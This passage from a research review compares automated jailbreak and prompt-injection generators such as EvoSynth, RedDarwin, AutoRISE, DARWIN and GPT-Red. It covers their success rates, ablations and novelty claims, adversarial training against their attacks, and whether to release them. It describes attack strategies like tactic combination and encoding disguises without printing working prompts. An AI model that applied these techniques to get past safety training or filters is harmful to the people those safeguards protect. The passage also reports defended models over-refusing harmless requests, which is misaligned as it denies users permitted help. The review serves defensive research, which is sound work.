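| Three combinations | 97.7% | 95.2% | 71.6% |
| Three new attacks | 97.2% | 85.0% | 55.1% |

The evolved programs kept most of their advantage when the requests changed, so they had not just memorised the development set. They lost more of it when the models changed, and the three new attacks lost the most. However, one weak result can greatly shift the average of a group of only three programs.

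The overall figure for unseen models hides a sharp split:

| Unseen model | Five originals | Eleven evolved programs |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.6% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.0% | 45.5% |

Evolution brought no average gain on Gemini 3.8 Flash. One evolved program reached 84% on that model, while another reached only 12% despite scoring 96.5% during development. Success on the development models appears to be a poor predictor of which program will work on a different model.

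The sample is also small, at 50 requests, so a single program's success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The averages are more precise, but they all use the same 50 requests. The rise from 38.5% to 76.3% is too large to be sampling error, but the ranking of individual programs is much less certain.

The judge is a smaller concern. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored the answers throughout, and a later release of it was one of the development targets. Two people who rechecked 100 answers agreed with the judge on 95% and 96% of them, and both counted slightly fewer successes.

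### RedDarwin with ten queries

In a final test, a coding agent could choose among the programs, change their code and react to the target's answers, with at most ten calls to the target per request. It succeeded on all 50 StrongREJECT requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% of them against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Against the first two models, its success rate after one call was higher than that of TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo or JailbreakSkill (a recent system that also stores attacks as code) after ten.

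The perfect score on GPT-5.6 Sol may be partly due to the use of its smaller relative, GPT-5.6 Luna, in development. None of the four development models was related to Claude Sonnet 5, so the 92% score there is better evidence that the collection works on an unfamiliar model.

The limit of ten calls suits RedDarwin better than TAP. RedDarwin has done most of its searching beforehand, while TAP tries four variations per prompt and would reach the limit after about two rounds. The limit also doesn't count calls to other models, and the systems differ widely in how many of those they make. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, the published attack LASH had also reached 80% on the same requests without any revision, though it was not limited to ten calls.

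## Whether writing code adds more than combining tactics

EvoSynth, AutoRISE and RedDarwin all reach high success rates, but writing code may not be the reason. Their agents also get detailed feedback, many chances to revise and a record of what worked before. A system that only combines tactics could have all of these.

### EvoSynth's claim and its later wording

Chen and colleagues made the boldest claim for writing code when they introduced EvoSynth in November 2025. They wrote that earlier automated systems are "confined to selecting, combining, or refining pre-existing attack strategies" and so cannot invent new attack mechanisms. Their examples include X-Teaming, AutoDAN-Turbo, AutoRedTeamer, WildTeaming and h4rm3l.

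Third-party sites that index research papers carry a different abstract for the same paper. That version describes many earlier systems as working "primarily in the prompt space" and not searching over executable code. It omits the claim that those systems cannot invent new attacks, and it does not call EvoSynth's own attacks "novel". If Chen and colleagues made this revision themselves, they have withdrawn the bolder part of their claim. The reported success rates are the same.

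The original wording runs two claims together:

- Searching over code finds more effective attacks than searching over tactics, because programs can express more.
- The attacks it finds are new in kind, with mechanisms that no earlier attack used.

A program might combine known tactics unusually well without using a new mechanism, and a system that writes no code might find a new mechanism by chance.

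The first claim needs experiments because, as with h4rm3l's generic primitives, more freedom can make good attacks harder to find.

### What EvoSynth's ablation removes

Chen and colleagues replaced one part of EvoSynth at a time with something simpler and averaged the results over seven target models:

| Part replaced | Replacement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 95.9% |
| Reconnaissance agent | A random choice from a fixed list of general tactics | 91.1% |
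| Learned choice among programs | A random choice | 89.6% |
| Coordinator | One pass through the other agents, with no second attempt | 84.6% |
| Code-writing agent | One model call that writes a single fixed prompt | 68.1% |

The EvoSynth paper attributes the last drop, 27.8 points, to the advantage of writing code over ordinary prompt engineering. But the replacement is weaker than ordinary prompt engineering because it doesn't revise its prompts, which even PAIR does. The change removes EvoSynth's code, its revisions based on the target's answers, and its store of earlier programs all at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

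X-Teaming's result in the same paper suggests that much of the loss can be recovered without code. X-Teaming averaged 85.7% using plans and rewrites in plain language. EvoSynth led it by at most 1.5 points on three of the seven targets, but by far more on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The version without a coordinator makes a slightly better comparison. It still writes code, and it scored 16.5 points higher than the version without the code-writing agent despite making only one pass. However, the code-writing agent can test and rewrite its program several times within that pass, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of writing code from the effect of revision.

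In smaller ablations in the appendix to the EvoSynth paper, the full system scored 98.7%. Success fell to 89.7% when the system stopped maintaining its store of programs and to 79.4% when it stopped selecting among them. Both versions still wrote code, so storing and choosing programs may explain a good part of the 27.8 points. How much is uncertain, because random choice lowered success by only 6.3 points in the main ablation.

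A fair test would compare the agent that writes code with one that writes tactics in words. Everything else would stay the same, including the feedback each agent sees, the number of revisions it makes and its ability to store what worked.

Chen and colleagues also looked for a link between a program's complexity and its success, using 775 programs that EvoSynth had written. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, programs that called other models more often tended to do better, but the correlation was only 0.20, so the number of calls accounts for about 4% of the variation in success. The researchers found no detectable link on GPT-4o or DeepSeek V3.2. They take the Claude result as support for the view that an algorithm-based approach is necessary, but all 775 attacks were programs, so the analysis doesn't compare them with attacks that don't use code.

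### Numbers, tactics or code

AutoRISE's ablation is a better test because Gautam and colleagues changed only what the agent could edit. In every condition, the agent started from the same nine tactics, got the same kind of feedback, and ran for 30 cycles against GPT-4.1.

| What the agent could edit | Highest ASR in any cycle | Average ASR, cycles 18–30 | Average composite score, cycles 18–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
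| Numbers, such as how often to use each tactic | 55% | 46% | 0.56 |
| Numbers, general instructions and new tactics in words | 83% | 64% | 0.62 |
| Anything in the file | 85% | 79% | 0.72 |

Freedom to write code added 15 points to the late average but only 2 to the peak. The late average reflects a typical attempt near the end of the run, including edits that AutoRISE then rejected. The peak is closer to what a red team would get in practice, because the team would save and use the best version. But the peak is the highest of 30 noisy results, each from five minutes of attacks, so luck probably inflates it. Running the best file from each condition several more times would show how much they really differ.

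Gautam and colleagues report one run of each condition. The 13 late cycles are not independent tests, because each starts from a file shaped by earlier edits, and one lucky idea could improve the results of every later cycle. The 33-point gap between editing numbers and editing everything is probably real. The 15-point gap between tactics and code is much less certain. The researchers note that they used only one target, and GPT-4.1 is a fairly easy one.

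The composite score gives some idea of where code helped. Subtracting the ASR part, which has a weight of 0.6, from the late averages leaves the terms for variety, novelty and coverage:

$$0.56 - 0.6\times 0.46 = 0.28 \quad\text{(numbers)}$$

$$0.62 - 0.6\times 0.64 = 0.24 \quad\text{(tactics)}$$

$$0.72 - 0.6\times 0.79 = 0.25 \quad\text{(everything)}$$

The unrestricted agent succeeded more often than the agent that wrote tactics, but its attacks had about the same combined score for variety and coverage.

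### How close the middle condition comes to AutoDAN-Turbo

The middle condition only loosely resembles methods such as AutoDAN-Turbo, which add tactics to a library while the surrounding procedure stays fixed, although Gautam and colleagues say it mirrors them. AutoDAN-Turbo retrieves tactics based on the target's latest answer and can try the same request 150 times, while the middle condition draws tactics according to preset weights. However, the middle condition used a much stronger model to write its tactics, with more detailed feedback. Its largest single improvement came from rewriting the general instructions to suit the target, rather than from adding a tactic to the library.

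More importantly, each new tactic in the middle condition had to be an independent entry, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo, WildTeaming and h4rm3l can all combine theirs. In AutoRISE's experiment, the unrestricted agent did most of the combining. It wrote eight prompt-building functions that each combined two or more of the original nine tactics, and it sent different harm categories to different functions. Some of the 15 points may therefore come from combining tactics, which doesn't require an agent that writes code. However, the restriction may not have mattered much, since a single written tactic can describe a mixture of two others.

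The unrestricted agent also changed how often it attacked each harm category. Gautam and colleagues list this among the changes that the narrower conditions ruled out, although the agent that edited only numbers could also adjust category weights. ASR here is the share of attempts that succeed, so an agent can raise it by attacking easy categories more often.

AutoRISE's two longer runs suggest that new techniques matter most when the known tactics fail. Against four easier models, three of the original nine tactics produced 90% of the successes. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the original tactics stalled at 1% to 2%, and two techniques the agent added later produced 97% of the successes.

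RedDarwin provides evidence of what coding agents can do without a stock of known attacks. Ma and colleagues gave two of them ten queries for each of 20 requests against Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| Agent | No stored attacks | The 47 published attacks | Published and evolved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Code | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Grok-Build | 30% | not listed | 50% |

Each of the 20 requests counts for 5 points, so the figures are rough. Still, an agent that could write free-form code did poorly until it had other people's attacks to work from. For these agents, code seems most useful for reworking known attacks.

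### Why varied prompts are weak evidence of invention

EvoSynth's case for the second claim, that its attacks are new in kind, rests mainly on how varied its prompts are. Chen and colleagues converted prompts to embeddings and measured the distance between each pair:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{E(a)\cdot E(b)}{\lVert E(a)\rVert\,\lVert E(b)\rVert}$$

Here $E(a)$ is the embedding of prompt $a$. The distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as the texts have less in common. The median distance was about 0.82 for EvoSynth and 0.63 for X-Teaming. Chen and colleagues argue that a system relying on a few known strategies would inevitably produce similar prompts, so EvoSynth's high median must reflect new mechanisms.

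A large distance between prompts doesn't show that they use different tactics, because the formula compares their text and not the reasons they work. If tactic A is applied to a question about tax forms and then to one about gardening, the formula will place the two prompts far apart because they share few words and little meaning. Two prompts on the same subject can be close together even if they exploit different weaknesses. The paper's main example is a program that makes random choices each time it runs, so it can produce many dissimilar prompts from one mechanism.

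The X-Teaming figure is not very stable either. X-Teaming's own paper gives an average distance of 0.466 between successful attack messages for the same request. The two figures for X-Teaming come from different samples, and one is a mean and the other a median, but the gap between them is almost as large as EvoSynth's lead over X-Teaming.

A second piece of evidence is that Llama Guard 3 flagged 10.2% of EvoSynth's opening prompts as unsafe, compared with 63.5% of X-Teaming's. But some of EvoSynth's programs disguise the request with standard text encodings, a type of attack that dates back to at least 2023, so the low flag rate does not by itself show that the attacks are new.

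EvoSynth also drew more on existing knowledge than Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They write that it operates "without reliance on pre-existing attack plans", but they instruct its reconnaissance agent to give detailed methods in each of five established families of attack that they name, though it may add others. The claim that AutoDAN-Turbo starts from scratch has the same weakness.

The same caution applies to the two techniques mainly responsible for the results of AutoRISE's run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The agent's standing instructions include a list of attack techniques and hints for strong models. One of the two techniques also has nearly the same name as an attack published in October 2024, which is among the 47 that Ma and colleagues started from. That technique was probably already known in the field, though it was new to AutoRISE's file.

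### Where RedDarwin's strong attacks come from

Ma and colleagues broke the 65 evolved programs that RedDarwin kept into 364 distinct mechanisms and counted how often each one recurred. Reuse was common, even among programs that had no assigned parents. But the most common mechanisms did not consistently appear in the strongest programs. Ma and colleagues conclude that an attack's strength depends on how its mechanisms work together, and that strong attacks often come from new combinations.

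The counts alone are weak support for this. They cover only the evolved programs, so they do not show which mechanisms came from the 47 published attacks and which the agent added. The number of mechanisms also depends on how finely one divides an attack.

The results for combined programs are stronger evidence. RedDarwin made 15 programs from pairs of parents, and 13 beat the better of their two parents. The average gain was 10.7 points, measured against parents that the agent had already revised. In the clearest case, the revised parents succeeded on 53% and 14.5% of requests, and their combination succeeded on 88%. The gain is somewhat inflated, because the agent could keep refining a combination on the same requests used to measure it. Giving the better parent the same extra refinement would have been a useful control.

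Ma and colleagues divided each attack program into six parts and found that the agent had made successful edits in all of them. The agent often changed how the target would interpret the task and what kind of answer it should give. Only one of the six parts was search and control flow, which is the hardest to change without writing code. Many of the improvements therefore probably came from edits that a system working in plain language could also have made.

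RedDarwin and EvoSynth share a co-author, Xingjun Ma, who is not lead author on either paper. RedDarwin's emphasis on recombination therefore does not come from a rival with a reason to play down EvoSynth.

### When a combination counts as new

A supporter of EvoSynth's original claim could reply that combining mechanisms inside a program is itself a form of invention. The reply has some force, because a program can join two mechanisms more closely than a list of tactics can. In a chain such as $f(g(x))$, the function $f$ simply receives whatever $g$ returns for the request $x$. A program can also use the target's last answer $r$, and let one mechanism set how the other works:

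$$f\big(x;\; g(x, r)\big)$$

Here $g$ reads the request and the answer instead of transforming the request, and its result determines what $f$ does next. Ma and colleagues describe this kind of integration in their case study of a program built from the same two published attacks as the 88% combination. Both mechanisms work on a shared intermediate version of the request, and the program overcomes limits that each has alone.

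Human researchers also build on earlier attacks. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that jailbreaks which look new mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. Its project page reports that a compact dictionary of these skills can reconstruct unseen attacks with high fidelity. This is weaker evidence if the skills are broad, since a few very general ones could describe almost any attack. If the hypothesis is right, a standard of novelty that excludes recombination would also exclude most human work.

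But the reply also weakens EvoSynth's criticism of earlier systems, because the claim that only EvoSynth invents holds them to a stricter standard. If a new combination counts as an invention, WildTeaming, AutoDAN-Turbo and h4rm3l can invent too, since all three produce combinations that nobody wrote for them. If it doesn't, EvoSynth hasn't shown that it invents either.

Novelty can mean at least three things here, and each needs different evidence:

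| What is new | Evidence needed | Systems with such evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the prompt | Distance from earlier prompts | Nearly all of them |
| The combination of mechanisms | A comparison with earlier attacks, part by part | RedDarwin, h4rm3l and WildTeaming, among others |
| The weakness in the target | Success against a target that resists all the known mechanisms | None so far |

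Only the last row matches the phrase "entirely new attack mechanisms" in EvoSynth's original abstract. The closest thing to such a test is X-Teaming, which writes no code, usually succeeding against the Llama model trained to resist ActorAttack. ActorAttack was the only earlier attack that model had learned to resist, so the result falls far short of showing a new weakness. It does show that an attack can get past a specific defence without any code.

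### Where h4rm3l and AutoRedTeamer belong

The difference between combining tactics and writing code is a matter of degree. What varies is how much of the attack a model can change in response to results:

| System | What a model can change | What the researchers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Tactics in words | How the system looks up tactics and retries |
| h4rm3l | Chains of text transformations, including new functions | The search and the response to a refusal |
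| AutoRedTeamer | The code of new attacks, but only before testing begins | How the system selects attacks and retries |
| EvoSynth | The program that writes the opening prompt, during the attack | How the conversation and retries proceed |
| AutoRISE and RedDarwin | Nearly the whole procedure | The scoring and the rule for keeping changes |

h4rm3l and AutoRedTeamer fall in the middle, and papers on later systems tend to place them too low. In a table comparing EvoSynth with earlier systems, Chen and colleagues mark AutoRedTeamer as unable to correct its own code, although its agent rewrites any new attack that scores below 30% in validation. Gautam and colleagues group it with systems that store strategies in natural language, although its tools are Python classes. h4rm3l is missing from the EvoSynth table and from the systems that Chen and colleagues tested, even though its attacks are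 also programs that turn a request into a prompt.

Like EvoSynth, AutoRedTeamer writes code, but once an attack has begun it behaves more like AutoDAN-Turbo. If its code-writing agent could rewrite code during an attack when the target refuses, most of the difference from EvoSynth would disappear.

h4rm3l turned out to be the most productive parent in RedDarwin's collection. It contributed to seven of the 15 combinations, including the six with the highest success rates, which ranged from 94% to 100% during development. When the agent revised h4rm3l by itself, it kept the idea of chaining transformations and added new operators, which the original search could not add to its list of primitives. Some of the revision's 52-point gain may come from removing that limit, but it also had a much newer model and many rounds of feedback.

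## Using generated attacks to train and test safer models

Developers can use a successful attack as training data, whether or not it counts as new. They usually pair each attack prompt with a safe answer, often a refusal, and fine-tune the model on these pairs. A model trained only on refusals may start to refuse harmless requests too, so developers also include harmless ones that look like attacks, paired with helpful answers. After fine-tuning, they attack the model again and test its ordinary abilities.

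### Fine-tuning on single prompts

In early 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on prompts from Rainbow Teaming. They report that the model resisted attacks far better afterwards, including attacks unlike those in its training data, and that its helpfulness fell by 0.5%. They trained it only on attack prompts and expect that mixing in ordinary requests would prevent the drop. They also suggest repeating the cycle of attack and training several times.

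*WildTeaming at Scale* introduced WildJailbreak, a much larger public dataset of about 262,000 pairs. GPT-4 wrote the direct requests, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers.

| Type of request | Pairs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and harmful | 50,050 | A refusal with an explanation |
| Direct and harmless, but similar in wording or topic to a harmful one | 50,050 | A helpful answer |
| Harmful, rewritten with two to seven tactics | 82,728 | The refusal from the direct version |
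| Harmless, rewritten to look like a jailbreak | 78,706 | A helpful answer |

WildTeaming filtered the harmful rewrites but did not check whether each one worked on a target.

The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples plus 50,000 pairs of each type, then trained other versions on parts of the safety data. The first three result columns show attack success rates, and the last shows how often the model refused harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

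| Safety data added | Direct HarmBench requests | New WildTeaming attacks | DAN templates | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Direct requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Rewritten requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

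Training on direct requests gave little protection against jailbreaks, and training on jailbreaks gave less protection against direct requests. The model trained without harmless examples refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. It also resisted the DAN templates less well than the model trained on all four types. The harmless examples may have taught the model to respond to the content of a request instead of its form, although the model trained without them probably also had less training data.

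Training on the full dataset had little effect on ordinary abilities. The score on one test of general conversation rose from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10, and the win rate on another fell from 75.9% to 74.6%. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming wording, the refusal rate for those questions rose from 8.4% to 8.8%.

These 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from a small model released in 2023, and the tests used fixed prompts that did not adapt to its refusals. WildJailbreak is still in use, and XGuard-Train and DARWIN both started from its direct harmful requests.

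### XGuard-Train's conversations

Rahman and colleagues used X-Teaming to turn 10,000 of those requests into XGuard-Train, a set of 30,000 conversations averaging about five turns. When an attack succeeded, they replaced the target's harmful answer with a refusal.

They fine-tuned two models on 14,000 of the conversations mixed with general examples. For comparison, they trained versions on general examples alone and on general examples plus SafeMTData, the earlier set of ActorAttack conversations. The table gives attack success rates.

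| Training data | X-Teaming on Llama 3.1 8B | ActorAttack on Llama 3.1 8B | X-Teaming on Qwen2.5 7B | ActorAttack on Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 80.5% | 44.0% | 79.2% | 21.4% |
| General and SafeMTData | 49.1% | 8.9% | 77.4% | 8.8% |
| General and XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 18.9% | 40.9% | 18.2% |

Each dataset protected best against the system that produced it. Training Qwen on XGuard-Train roughly halved X-Teaming's success rate but lowered ActorAttack's by only 3 points, while training it on SafeMTData barely reduced X-Teaming's.

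XGuard-Train had a better average than SafeMTData on both models. Rahman and colleagues credit the variety of its attacks, but its size may also have helped. They describe it as 20 times as large as SafeMTData in one place and 10 times in another. By either figure, even the 14,000 conversations they used from it were several times as many as SafeMTData contains.

The protection also weakened when the attacker had more tries. With 50 plans and ten turns per conversation, X-Teaming's success against the Llama model trained on XGuard-Train rose from 22.6% to 52.2%. The paper's results table lists this 52.2% beside 80.5% for the model without safety data. The 80.5% appears to come from the smaller attack budget and, if so, the comparison understates the benefit of training.

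General knowledge scores stayed the same. Accuracy on school-level maths problems was unchanged for Llama but fell from 70% to 63% for Qwen (SafeMTData lowered it to 33%). The error rate on XSTest rose from 24.0% to 28.0% for Llama and fell from 34.9% to 27.8% for Qwen. These figures don't separate needless refusals from failures to refuse, which matters because XGuard-Train started entirely from harmful requests.

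### GPT-Red's self-play

A fixed dataset goes out of date as attackers change their methods. Two projects from July 2026 instead keep generating attacks against a defence as it improves.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections and, to a lesser extent, jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, unlike the jailbreaks in HarmBench, the user's own request is usually harmless.

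GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which attacker and defender train against each other. One round works like this:

1. The system picks a task, a defender model, a goal for the attacker and a place where an outsider could insert text.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. It can write and run code as it works.
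3. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real outsider could not control. A rejected attack earns no reward.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

Rewarding the defender for finishing the task discourages it from refusing everything, since a defender that did so would earn little. WildJailbreak's harmless requests have much the same purpose.

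In early trials with a single defender, the attacker kept using a narrow set of attacks. Training it against many defenders encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. Attacks that an early version of the attacker found against one of nine models often failed on the other eight. In a separate experiment, defenders trained by self-play became robust faster than defenders trained against attackers that did not learn, and they ended up more robust.

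The whole run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to help train GPT-5.6.

### GPT-Red against people and against GPT-5.6

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. None of the scenarios appeared in GPT-Red's training.

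Part of GPT-Red's lead over people probably comes from extra tries. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red could also test drafts, and it had trained against earlier OpenAI models, possibly including GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may find kinds of attack that it never tries.

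GPT-5.6's resistance depends on how the test differs from its training:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, placed in the conversation itself | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red's attacks in the competition scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
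| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | None succeeded |

An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the time. The adversarial training may not account for the whole gain, because the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not suffer and that it did not achieve its robustness by refusing legitimate requests, but gives no figures for either claim in its announcement.

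Even a low failure rate can matter when an attacker has many tries. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that stronger injections succeed about 3.8% of the time, so many would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 18 tries. However, the competition test left out the additional safeguards OpenAI places around its models, so the risk in an actual product could be quite different.

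### DARWIN's attacker and filter

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) leave the target model unchanged and train a separate filter that labels each prompt as safe or unsafe. This avoids damaging the model's abilities, and the same filter can protect several models.

DARWIN's attacker combines tactics, much like *MAJIC*, an earlier system with the same lead author. The attacker expands its library from 50 tactics to 200 by drawing on public sources, mutating existing tactics and analyzing failed attacks. It adds a new tactic only if the tactic differs enough from the others and succeeds at least 80% of the time on a small test model. During an attack, it applies up to three tactics in sequence and learns which ones work well after others.

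The filter starts from Qwen3Guard, an existing open model, and trains for 20 rounds of 500 examples each. In every round, the attacker disguises both harmful and harmless prompts, trying to make the filter mislabel them. The filter then trains on the disguised prompts and their originals by minimising

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(G_\theta(\tilde{x}), y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(G_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

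Here $x$ is the original prompt, $\tilde{x}$ is the disguised version, $y$ is the correct label and $G_\theta$ is the filter. CE, or cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the filter gives less probability to the correct label. The disguise never changes the label, so a question about tax forms is still labelled "safe" even if tactic A makes it look suspicious. The second term stops the filter from getting worse on plain prompts while it learns to recognise disguised ones.

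Nine tenths of the examples are harmless, so the filter is trained on only about 500 disguised harmful prompts. It caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks, compared with 84.7% for the original Qwen3Guard and 89.0% for the best rival filter.

It let through nearly all ordinary questions and 97.6% of XSTest's harmless ones, but only 80.0% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, which resemble harmful ones, compared with 59.0% for the best rival. The rate fell to 59.0% without disguised harmless prompts in training, and to 25.0% without any harmless prompts.

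Qi and colleagues also tested how much the continuous updating contributed, using the same number of training examples each time:

| Source of the training attacks | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| A fixed dataset from the finished attacker | 89.6% |
| The finished attacker, generating new attacks against the current filter | 92.5% |
| An attacker that develops without feedback from the filter | 91.7% |
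| An attacker that develops along with the filter | 95.0% |

Generating new attacks during training and letting the attacker develop each added about 3 points.

The DARWIN attacker is further evidence that attackers that don't write code can be strong. With up to 60 queries per request, it succeeded on 93.7% of HarmBench requests against GPT-5.5 and 78.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. A simpler attacker that drew at random from 200 collected tactics succeeded on only 25.2% against Claude, so the size of the tactic library does not explain the result.

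### Resistance to unfamiliar attacks

A defence trained on one generator's attacks may learn patterns specific to that generator. Training on WildJailbreak or XGuard-Train gave less protection against attacks from other sources, but the tests included only one or two such sources.

DARWIN used a more careful test, in which Qi and colleagues kept whole families of attacks out of training, grouped by how the attacks work rather than how they are worded. They used 30 tactics from these families to disguise 100 harmful requests. An early version of the filter missed 54% of the resulting prompts, and the final version missed 26%. When the attacker was limited to its original 50 tactics throughout training, the filter still missed 49%.

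Training against a growing variety of attacks therefore helps the filter block unfamiliar ones, although about a quarter still got through. The true share may be higher, because these prompts were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the filter. The filter also judges one prompt at a time, and the tests did not include attacks spread over a conversation.

A defence trained against one attacker can fail almost completely against another. Qi and colleagues used DARWIN's attacker on models from two rival projects, MAGIC and LSA, which, like DARWIN, had trained attackers and defenders together. The attacker succeeded on 97% to 100% of requests against three MAGIC models and 92% against the LSA model. They do not report testing DARWIN's own filter against the rival attackers.

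Most of the evidence that GPT-5.6 resists attacks comes from GPT-Red, which also helped to train it. The exception is a set of attacks that people wrote for a competition, but these were old attacks replayed without changes. RedDarwin's perfect score against GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a model can resist injections well but jailbreaks poorly. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, because GPT-Red's training concentrated on prompt injections.

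### Whether to publish the generators

The same system can help a developer repair a model and help someone else attack it. Most of these researchers chose to publish. *WildTeaming at Scale* argues that AI companies keep their safety training data private even when they release a model's weights, so outside researchers have little data to study or train on. The team released its code, its models and the WildJailbreak dataset.

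Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse X-Teaming, but they think the benefits significantly outweigh the added risk, because motivated attackers would probably discover the same weaknesses anyway. They released their code, data and trained models, and require users to agree to terms that allow only research and defence. These terms may deter careless misuse, but they can do little to stop someone who is willing to lie about their purpose.

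Qi and colleagues released DARWIN's filter along with its attack code and all 200 tactics. In their ethics statement, they say they tested the prompts only under controlled conditions and that the release supports reproducible research. The statement does not cover how others might use the attacker.

OpenAI instead keeps GPT-Red internal so that malicious users can't exploit the skills it learned in training, though it has published a paper about the model with examples of its attacks. Independent discovery is also a weaker argument for releasing a system like GPT-Red, since few groups could afford to train one.

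Releasing code probably makes attacks easier to reuse, since Fang and colleagues rebuilt attacks much more successfully with the original code than from the papers alone. But withholding it also makes it harder for defenders to run a fair test. One compromise would be to publish the trained filter and give the attack generator only to vetted researchers. A public training set is harder to make safe, because the prompts are still attacks even when every answer is a refusal.
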